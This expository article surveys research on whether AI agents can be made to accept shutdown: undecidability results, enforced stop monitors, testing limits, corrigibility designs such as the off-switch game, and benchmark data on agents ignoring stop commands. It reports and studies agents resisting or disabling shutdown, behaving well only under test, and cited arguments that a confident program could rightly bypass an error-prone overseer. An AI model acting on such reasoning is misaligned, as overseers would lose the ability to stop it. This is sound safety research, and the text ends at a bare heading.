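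Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, and argue that restricted programs are of no use here because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a general-purpose language and takes the state of the world as input. CSER answers that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary subroutines. That seems logically right, but the restriction would seriously limit today's AI agents, which routinely write and run new programs.

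One compromise is to restrict the programs that an agent may run. Linux does something similar with eBPF, a way of loading small programs into its kernel. A verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. Pérez-Acle proves that for any checker of this kind that never approves an unsafe program, there is a safe program, only slightly longer than the checker's own code, that it fails to approve.

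*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an AI an architecture that always reaches an end state after finitely many steps. This avoids the halting problem, but those steps could take a thousand years, so an operator would still need a deadline.

Careful design also gives no protection once an intruder has rewritten the program. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) asks whether an agent modified by attackers will ever violate corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. The halting problem makes this undecidable for arbitrary agents, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for all of them. Nayebi also proves that checking becomes tractable if it covers only a limited number of steps, but passing such a check does not show that the agent will obey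 a stop command that comes later.

### Finite machines and deadlines

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* possible states. If it receives no new input and has not finished after 2^*m* steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat the same cycle forever. A checker could therefore determine whether the machine will finish by running it for 2^*m* steps. But even 100 bits of memory allow about 10³⁰ states, and at a billion steps per second the check could take 40 trillion years.

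The question is easier to answer when the program has a deadline. A checker can find out whether a program exits within a million steps of a stop command by running it for that many steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answered well before the deadline, the program would still have time to do the opposite, and the prediction would be wrong.

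Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program until its deadline was right every time. The other seven, including one that searched the code for forbidden instructions and one that guessed at random, were wrong every time.

Programs like these are rare unless someone builds them deliberately. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them performed a forbidden action, and a trial run of 128 steps caught every one. Real software is far larger, so these figures do not apply to it. The comparison still suggests that the worst case matters most when an intruder or a capable agent is trying to defeat the checker.

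If a reliable check means running the program right up to the deadline, the operator may as well run it for real and cut it off there:

```
when "stop" arrives:
    steps_left = 1,000,000

before each later step of the program:
    if steps_left is 0: terminate the program
    steps_left = steps_left - 1
```

With this supervisor, the wrapper stops within a million steps whatever P is, so nobody has to know whether it would have exited by itself. On a real computer, a timer that regularly interrupts the processor replaces the step counter.

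### What an outside monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, who defined the fail-stop processor, later worked out which rules a supervisor of this kind can enforce. His paper *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation.

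"The program takes at most a million steps after the signal" is a safety property, because taking step 1,000,001 would violate it. The monitor can enforce this limit by terminating the program just before that step. "The program eventually stops after the signal" is not a safety property, because it sets no deadline, and however long the program has been observed running, it might still stop later.

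Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by terminating the program, because the user goes on waiting afterward. If the rule counts execution steps, the monitor can enforce it, since a terminated program takes no more steps.

Schneider does not discuss stop deadlines, but the same reasoning gives a better result for the rule "halts within *t* seconds of the signal". The program breaks this rule only by taking a step after the deadline, which it cannot do once the monitor has terminated it. The monitor needs its own clock and must begin the termination early enough to finish within *t* seconds.

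Terminating a program can enforce only rules that an idle program satisfies. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the program provide it. For the same reason, a monitor can keep a program from running past its deadline but cannot make it finish its clean-up or bring a chemical plant to a safe state.

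Schneider also lists requirements for the monitor: it must be able to terminate the program, the program must be unable to alter the monitor's code or records, and the monitor must observe every relevant step, which is complete mediation again. An engineer now has to prove that the monitor and its host meet these requirements, instead of proving that the program obeys. This is usually easier because a step counter takes a few lines of code and its author can write it with a proof in mind, although the host is much larger.

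### A kernel with a proof

Some hosts do have proofs. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that the C code behaves as its specification requires in every possible situation. The kernel therefore never crashes, and it finishes handling every request a program makes to it. The proof settles for this one program a question that no checker can settle for all programs. The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools, and the proof is about 200,000 lines long.

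The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work compared the compiled program with the C code on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. The hardware assumption remains. A fault that flips a bit in memory, or a device that writes directly into the kernel's memory, can make the kernel do things that the proof excludes. The proof also shows only that the code matches the specification, so if the specification describes the wrong behaviour, the code will behave wrongly too.

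The seL4 kernel has been proved free of implementation bugs, provided the hardware works as assumed. This weakens the argument that only hardware can guarantee a stop because operating systems have bugs of their own. A purely hardware control also depends on working hardware. But few AI agents run directly on seL4. Most run on Linux, macOS or Windows, whose kernels are thousands of times larger and have no such proof.

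### Why the method does not carry over to a large learned model

Engineers could verify the ordinary code in an AI agent the way they verified seL4. The model is harder to verify, because someone would have to prove that it never requests another action after a user tells the agent to stop. Proving that the model halts is not the difficulty. A typical language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a reply with a length limit always ends.

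A proof needs a formal specification, and nobody has one for "the user has told the agent to stop". Summer Yue's three messages to OpenClaw used different words, but a person would immediately understand them all as orders to stop. A list of stop phrases is precise enough for a proof, but ordinary code can match a list, so an engineer who had one would not need to rely on the model.

Even with a specification, a proof would require an understanding of how the model works. The developers of seL4 had a reason for each line of code and designed the kernel so that they could turn those reasons into a proof. Training produces a model's billions of numerical weights by adjusting them over many examples, and no one can state what most of them are for. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore consider it infeasible at present to understand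 machine learning well enough for a proof, and they describe existing proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

Checking every input isn't possible either. A model that takes 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible inputs of that length alone.

### How much a clean test shows

If nobody can prove that a program obeys, people can still test it. Suppose it fails to stop with the same probability *p* every time, and that the trials do not affect one another. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

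(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails at most 3 times in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the program would pass all 10,000 trials less than 5% of the time. This bound is useful, but it doesn't guarantee obedience. If people send a million stop commands a year to copies of the program, as many as 300 could fail.

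The number of trials grows quickly as the target becomes stricter:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for one machine at a minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A single failure during testing worsens the bound, so the tester needs more trials to reach the same target. If the developer fixes the fault, the result is a new program, and strictly speaking the count of trials restarts from zero. The same applies whenever a developer updates a model.

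### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

The last row of the table is realistic. Bloomfield and Rushby put the usual requirement for the most critical computer-controlled systems at less than one failure in a billion demands. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate such figures. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which works out to about 10 billion hours between failures. A single copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

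Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to remove bugs as they appear, measure how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In data from an experimental program, the rate fell steadily with each bug removed. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. The calculated reliability is very high, provided that the versions fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Likewise, if a stop mechanism and its backup each fail once in 10,000 attempts, both will fail together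 once in 100 million attempts only if their failures are independent. They could fail together much more often if they rely on the same kernel.

Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the required reliability is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

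Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is that testing becomes practical if a system receives inputs rarely and a tester can try them quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. This exception looks promising for stop commands because people seldom send them and a laboratory can run thousands of copies of an agent at once.

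But each trial has to reproduce the conditions in which real stop commands arrive. Yue's agent had condensed a long conversation and was in the middle of a bulk deletion. Sending "stop" to a freshly started agent would not test that state. If an agent needs two hours of work to reach it, each trial takes two hours, and testing loses most of its speed.

### When the program behaves differently under test

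The 3/*n* bound depends on representative trials, meaning that the program is as likely to fail in the test as in real use. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that changes over time requires more testing, because a tester has to measure it at each stage of a mission.

A program that can recognise a test breaks the assumption that trials show how it will behave in use. If it always stops in the laboratory and never stops outside, it will pass every trial, whether there are 10,000 or 10 billion. The bound calculated from those trials is still correct for the failure rate under test, but it is unrelated to the failure rate in use.

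Even software without AI or goals of its own can behave well only when it is being tested. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. AI models can behave this way without their developers intending it, and experiments have found that some models can detect when they are being tested. Running more trials of the same kind does not reveal the problem. The tester has to make the trials indistinguishable from real use, or find evidence that doesn't depend on the program's behaviour in tests.

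### Guarding a component that nobody can assure

Given these limits, Bloomfield and Rushby advise placing as little trust as possible in a learned model. Critical systems need more reliability than testing can demonstrate, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding the model with simpler systems, some of them conventional software that engineers can verify. Engineers have long taken much the same approach when they had to include off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in a critical system.

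They contrast this with efforts to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning and automated examination. They see merit in both and expect real systems to combine them. For a stop command, the cautious approach is to design the stop without relying on the model's willingness to obey. Training a model to obey may still make failures rarer, but the guarantee should not depend on it.

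Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the approach has a weakness when a guard has to perceive the world. A guard that keeps a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles must first detect them, which usually takes machine learning, so the guard has some of the same problems as the system it guards. A stop button avoids this because a person does the perceiving and the guard only has to register the press. But a system that stops an agent automatically must first detect that the agent is misbehaving, which may require another learned model.

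## Whether a goal-directed program can be designed to accept shutdown

Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious approach leaves the model's willingness to obey out of the guarantee. Other researchers have tried to secure that willingness by choosing goals that give a program no reason to resist. They treat the program as an agent, which in decision theory means anything that chooses actions according to their expected results. Saying that an agent "prefers" something means only that it chooses as if it did.

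### Why a program might resist a stop command

Suppose a program scores 10 points if it finishes a report by midnight and 0 if it does not. It estimates a 30% chance that its operator will press a stop button before then. It could disable the button, but that would take time and lower the finished report's score to 9.

```
leave the button alone:  0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
disable the button:      1.0 × 9            = 9
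```

A program that maximises its expected score will disable its stop button, because it cannot finish its task after a shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and it applies even to a program with no survival instinct.

The argument applies only to a program that knows about the shutdown button and can affect it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know about the button and can't affect it, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. The result also depends on everything the program values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that a program that also cared about its operator's wishes might not interfere with the button.

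Raising the score for shutdown can cause the opposite problem. If shutdown scored 20 points, the program would press the button itself instead of writing the report.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues set out what a better design would have to achieve. As Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, summarises their conditions, the program should:

- have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button;
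- have no incentive to prevent people from pressing it;
- have no incentive to press it itself;
- have an incentive to create other programs only if they also obey shutdown commands.

The last condition matters because a program could shut down obediently and leave its helpers, or subagents, running. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt therefore separate the program's decision to obey from whether it and all its subagents have shut down. They also define a stricter standard, described in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024). The program must always shut down on request, it must make sure it receives the request whenever continuing would do more harm than good on average, and shutting down must never be harmful.

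### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference, from 2010, is to compensate the program for shutting down. On shutdown it receives whatever score it would have expected from carrying on. In the example, the operator's button now also pays 10 points:

```
leave the button alone:  0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10
disable the button:      1.0 × 9             = 9
```

The program leaves the button alone because disabling it takes resources and no longer brings any benefit. It also gains nothing by pressing the button, since its score is the same whether or not the button is pressed.

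This balance is easy to upset. Carey considers a program that can use the button's physical or computing resources for something else. If dismantling the button raised the report's score to 10.1, the program would dismantle it. It would also leave the shutdown button out of any new programs it builds if that saved a little effort.

A designer could try to fix this by continually adjusting the compensation to equal the score from avoiding shutdown, including the extra 0.1. The program would then be exactly indifferent, and the theory would no longer determine what it does. Letting a person break the tie doesn't help much. The program would be indifferent whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, so the person would make most of its decisions.

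### Learning that ignores interruptions

Utility indifference applies to programs that calculate with an explicit goal. Many programs instead use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and gradually favour those that bring the most reward. These programs can learn to avoid interruptions because interruptions reduce their reward.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for working outdoors is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside even though the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

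Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour. The robot's records then show that it took the action "stop", and not that carrying boxes sometimes fails. Whether this removes the bias depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each step they move the old estimate towards a new figure, which is, leaving out the usual discount for later rewards:

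```
Q-learning:  reward + estimated value of the best next action
Sarsa:       reward + estimated value of the next action actually taken
```

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, which earns nothing by itself. If the operator lets it continue, the next action is carrying a box, worth 1. If the operator interrupts, the next action is stopping, worth 0. Sarsa averages the two and values going outside at 0.5, which is less than sorting. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, even when the operator prevents it, so it values going outside at 1. A robot using Q-learning therefore keeps going outside and does not learn to avoid the operator.

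Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn the best behaviour while following a different one. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), off-policy agents behave as if they will always act optimally in future, so they disregard the possibility that someone will change their behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

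The proof requires an environment with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible mistakes. The learner must also keep trying every action in every situation. Constant interruptions would prevent that, so a press of the button takes effect only with a certain probability, which rises towards 1 as learning goes on. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that a press has no effect at step *t* is *c*/log *t*, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, about 7% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps. A smaller *c* reduces the failures but leaves the learner fewer chances to explore.

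The theorem also assumes that the override works, and shows only that the program will not learn to resist it. A program that does not take the button into account has no incentive to protect it, and might accidentally break it while doing something else.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that has a positive reason to keep its off switch working. The program's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is, so it treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad.

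The program has a plan in mind and three choices. It can act at once without giving the person a chance to intervene, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Suppose it believes that the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that the person knows which. A perfect overseer allows the plan if it is good and switches the program off if it is bad:

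```
act at once:        0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
switch itself off:  0
propose and wait:   0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0     = 8
```

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting because the overseer prevents the bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational overseer, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the program assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

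Real overseers make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*:

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only while *e* is below one third. With a less reliable overseer, the program does better by its own reckoning if it bypasses the switch. The limit falls quickly as the program becomes more confident in its plan:

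| Program's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2*e* | 3.9% |
| 99.8% | 9.94 | 9.98 − 10.02*e* | 0.4% |

A program that is certain of its plan accepts shutdown only from an overseer who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a program should sometimes refuse to be shut down. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

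A constant error rate is a simplification. In their own model, a fallible person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version, the person would wrongly allow the −20 plan 12% of the time and wrongly block the +10 plan 27% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, which is still better than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the program's choice depends on five statistics.

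Designers cannot simply make the program as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing plans worth proposing. The game also assumes that the person is the program's only source of information about what is good. If the program could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. If its research raised its confidence from 80% to 98%, an overseer who errs 10% of the time would no longer be worth consulting.

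The program and the person may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies this case and finds that giving either of them more information can increase or decrease how much the program defers to the person.

The way developers collect human judgements can also make people look less reliable than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) traces this problem to asking people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. People may then choose at random and reverse themselves later. A program that learns from these choices will estimate that the person is error-prone, which weakens its reason to defer to them.

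### When the program's model is wrong

Carey objects that these results hold only if the designers got the program's beliefs and its model of human values right, whereas people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong.

In Carey's example, a program chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the program count the −50 as +54. The faulty program is still uncertain about human values, but an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop, because it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, and both are higher than the value of the safe action.

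The fault causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. Since the program can never gain more than 2, the person would be better off without it, whatever strategy they use.

Carey then gives the program a hard-coded rule to shut down on command, regardless of its calculations. The person can now order the safe action, and then order a shutdown if the program has started the risky one. The result is 1 in the 90% of cases where the program works and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty program can avoid the situation in which the rule applies, it will, and the average is negative again.

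Carey therefore argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions. For example, a system might need only one small, verified module to work correctly, even if its model of human values has errors. Such a module would be an enforced stop if it were outside the program and the program could not bypass it.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley approaches the problem more generally, by asking what any agent would do near a shutdown button if its preferences met certain conditions. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. In the basic setting, its choice affects only the probability of a press. Thornley proves three theorems, which say roughly the following:

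- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will pay a cost now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will pay more.

The last result is worrying because patience makes an agent useful for long projects. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day while it runs, and can cut the chance of a shutdown tomorrow from 30% to 10%. That reduction is worth 0.2 points if the agent counts only tomorrow's point, and 20 points if it counts the next 100 days equally.

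The conditions look harmless. One is that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Another is that adding a third option does not change its preference between two others. A third is that its preferences depend only on the results of tampering with the button, not on the tampering itself. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, developers have to be sure that it violates at least one of these conditions. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly help.

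### Preferences that leave some outcomes unranked

Thornley's proposed solution uses incomplete preferences and depends on distinguishing two ways of having no preference. An agent that is indifferent between two outcomes will choose whichever one is slightly improved. This is why utility indifference failed when dismantling the button brought an extra 0.1 points. An agent with a preferential gap does not rank the outcomes at all, and a slight improvement to one of them need not change that. For example, a person who can't choose between two careers might still be unable to choose after one employer offers another ten pounds a year.

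The proposal is to give an agent preferences only between sequences of events that last equally long. The agent prefers collecting three coins in two steps to collecting two in the same number of steps. But it has no preference between three coins in two steps and five coins, or even fifty, in five steps.

These preferences could protect a stop button. Suppose the agent may run for a short or a long time whatever it does, and blocking the button makes a long run more likely but uses up one coin. Blocking then leaves the agent one coin worse off whether the run is short or long. Because the agent gives no weight to the change in the odds, it has a reason not to block the button. If blocking uses up no coins, however, these preferences do not rule it out.

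Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds. The agents collect coins and can press a button that extends the game. Training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible for each length of game and for choosing among the available lengths at random. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

An agent made safe in this way can miss out on rewards, which Thorstad illustrates with a game that lasts two steps unless the agent extends it to five. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects both coins. An agent trained the new way does so only half the time, and that would not change if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning of the word, since it compares an agent's result only with the best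 possible result in a game of the same length.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

The program's preference could also depend on what the operator has said, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that it must. Suppose shutting down has a fixed value *s* to the program, carrying on has a fixed value *c*, and the program adds the value of its task result to whichever applies. Let *d* be the largest possible difference in value between two task results.

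- For the program never to resist an order to shut down, *s* must exceed *c* + *d*.
- For it never to shut down without an order, *c* must exceed *s* + *d*.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 2*d*, which is impossible because *d* cannot be negative. A bonus for doing whatever the operator has ordered avoids this contradiction. The program receives the bonus for shutting down after a stop command and for carrying on otherwise.

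For a single task of limited value, a finite bonus for obeying a stop command is enough. If the task is worth at most 10 points, a bonus of 11 makes obeying the better choice. But if the program can complete two such tasks by disobeying, their combined value of 20 exceeds the bonus. No fixed bonus is large enough for an unlimited number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because adding 1 or 10 to infinity gives the same result, so the program would score good and bad work the same.

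Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend lexical priority. The program first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and considers the value of the task only to choose between equally obedient options. No amount of task value can justify disobedience. They support this recommendation with the argument about unlimited tasks rather than a separate theorem, so they have not shown that ordinary utilities always fail.

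Absolute priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a program that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive a car at all, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a stop command easier to handle because its meaning is relatively clear. Still, a program that took the absolute priority of stop commands literally might give up any amount of useful work to make itself slightly less likely to miss one.

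Benavoli and colleagues' model also takes the operator's command as given and, as they acknowledge, leaves out time. A program could obey every command it receives and still act earlier to prevent anyone from giving one, the behaviour Thornley's third theorem predicts. Training is also difficult, because if the examples people provide do not record whether the operator had ordered a shutdown, the program will learn to prefer whichever outcome was more common. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to implement their design in a real system to future work.

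### A program whose main goal is to be off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops an idea from earlier work by Jarryd Martin and colleagues and by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. The program's primary goal is its own shutdown, with useful work as its second choice. Such a program would be useless if it could shut down at will, so the designers make that difficult. While the program is too weak to reach the off switch, its best available option is to do the work. If it becomes more capable than its designers expected, it reaches the switch and turns itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

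Conitzer proposes two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The program works in the inner one, with a restricted channel to the people it serves. The off switch is between the two. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any capability that would worry the designers also lets the program out. For example, if they worry that the program will gain unrestricted internet access, they could set up a public web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits, and tell the program about the page. To detect an ability to manipulate people, they could set puzzles about what people are thinking. Solving these should be easier than manipulating someone in practice.

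A program whose goal is to be shut down could still do harm before it shuts down. It might damage the outside world to make its shutdown more certain, or create other AI systems to check that it stays off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a subtler failure, in which a program rewarded during training for steps towards shutdown may come to value the steps themselves and stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

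Conitzer gives an informal proof that the scheme would prevent developers from ever creating a dangerous system. It needs four assumptions about every dangerous level of capability:

1. Some lower level is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will build and fully evaluate a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That system will immediately escape and press the switch.
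4. Developers will then stop building stronger systems.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions because a weaker system would have shut itself down first and the developers would have heeded the warning. Conitzer presents them mainly to show how much could go wrong. Designers might overlook a dangerous capability, or capabilities might jump past the warning level between one system and the next. The last assumption depends on the developers, who might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and switching the program back on, especially if competitors were doing the same.

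### From an ideal agent to a trained one

All these designs make an assumption similar to Conitzer's third, that the system will actually pursue the goal its designers intended. The off-switch game needs a program that is uncertain about human values in the right way, and Thornley's proposal needs one that does not rank runs of different lengths against each other. A program with the required properties would provably accept shutdown, or at least have no incentive to resist it.

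Developers cannot simply write such properties into a large language model. They can state a goal in a prompt, but the model's training also affects what it does. Conitzer gives the example of a model trained to complete every objective it receives. If the model is told to shut down quickly, and to do another task only if it cannot shut down, it might delay the shutdown until it has finished the task.

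Perez sees real progress in this research but no robust solution yet. One of these designs can guarantee that a particular trained system will accept shutdown only if the system meets the design's assumptions, and nobody has shown that one does. The available methods for showing this are proof and testing, which have the same limits here as in showing that a program will obey a stop command.

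## How often AI agents comply when told to stop

In 63,000 recent tests, AI agents usually stopped when told to, but the rate varied widely with the model, the task and how the request reached the agent.

### Turning a recorded run into a shutdown test

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) take a recording of an agent at work, which contains its instructions, messages and tool output. They cut the recording at some point, insert a request to shut down, and ask a model for the next reply. Almost any recorded run can be turned into a test this way, and the model being tested can differ from the one in the recording.

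The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The instructions identify the trusted operator's key in advance, and a conventional program checks the signature. This lets the model distinguish its operator's orders from text that someone has slipped into its data, but the check is optional.

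The recordings come from three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains repairs to real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. The team took 50 tasks or sessions from each collection and tried six kinds of request at ten points. The requests included a plain order to stop and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget.

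The first figure in each table cell is the share of replies in which the model stopped. The second is the share in which it did not comply and instead postponed the shutdown, refused it or proposed more work.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% / 0.9% | 73.9% / 11.7% | 89.9% / 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6% / 3.6% | 71.5% / 8.5% | 97.4% / 1.7% |
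| Kimi K3 | 96.3% / 0.3% | 94.1% / 3.9% | 93.1% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% / 0.6% | 98.8% / 1.1% | 100% / 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% / 0% | 99.4% / 0.4% | 98.6% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.97% / 0.03% | 99.7% / 0.3% | 98.0% / 0% |
| Fable 5 | 97.1% / 0.1% | 93.9% / 0% | 99.9% / 0% |

The two figures often add up to less than 100% because some replies, such as empty or malformed ones, contained neither a stop nor any work. Biyani and colleagues use non-compliance as their main measure, which suits a study of resistance, but the first figure is more useful to someone trying to stop an agent. For example, DeepSeek carried on, postponed or refused in only 8.5% of the Terminal-Bench tests, but it gave no usable answer in a further 20%.

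Fable 5 had no non-compliant replies in 3,000 Terminal-Bench tests, but this zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the tests came from only 50 tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, which assumes independent trials, the failure rate under test should be at most 0.1%. Counting each task as a single trial raises that bound to 6%. A fair upper bound lies somewhere between the two.

### Which requests the agents disregarded

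For some models, compliance depended considerably on the kind of request. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply 27.5% of the time when asked to stop because of an emergency elsewhere in the company, compared with 2.3% when told the task had been cancelled. Non-compliance was lowest for cancellations in all three collections.

Timing also mattered, but its effect varied. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end, while Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%.

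A separate model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason they gave:

- On Terminal-Bench, 39% described the request as suspicious, and 22% put the task first. Most of the suspicious replies came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in those cases.
- On SWE-bench, 52% gave no reason, and 14% pointed out that the work was nearly finished.
- On SWE-chat, 26% put the task first, and 18.5% agreed to stop but chose the reply that means "postpone".

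That last group looks more like confusion about the reply format than resistance. Other replies misread the request. When Kimi received the budget warning, which included an order to stop, it wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Suspicion of the request is understandable, because in the Terminal-Bench tests it appeared at the end of a tool's output, where an attacker's text might also appear. A model's stated reasons are only a rough guide to what produced its reply.

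The models sometimes failed to comply with a stop command even after confirming the operator's signature. On SWE-chat, successful checks preceded 74% of all replies but only 61% of the non-compliant ones, so non-compliance was less common after a successful check. The difference was largest for Qwen on Terminal-Bench, where it failed to comply in 1.8% of the tests with a confirmed signature and 28.7% of the others. The models chose when to check, so checking may not be what made them obey.

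### Taking the signature away

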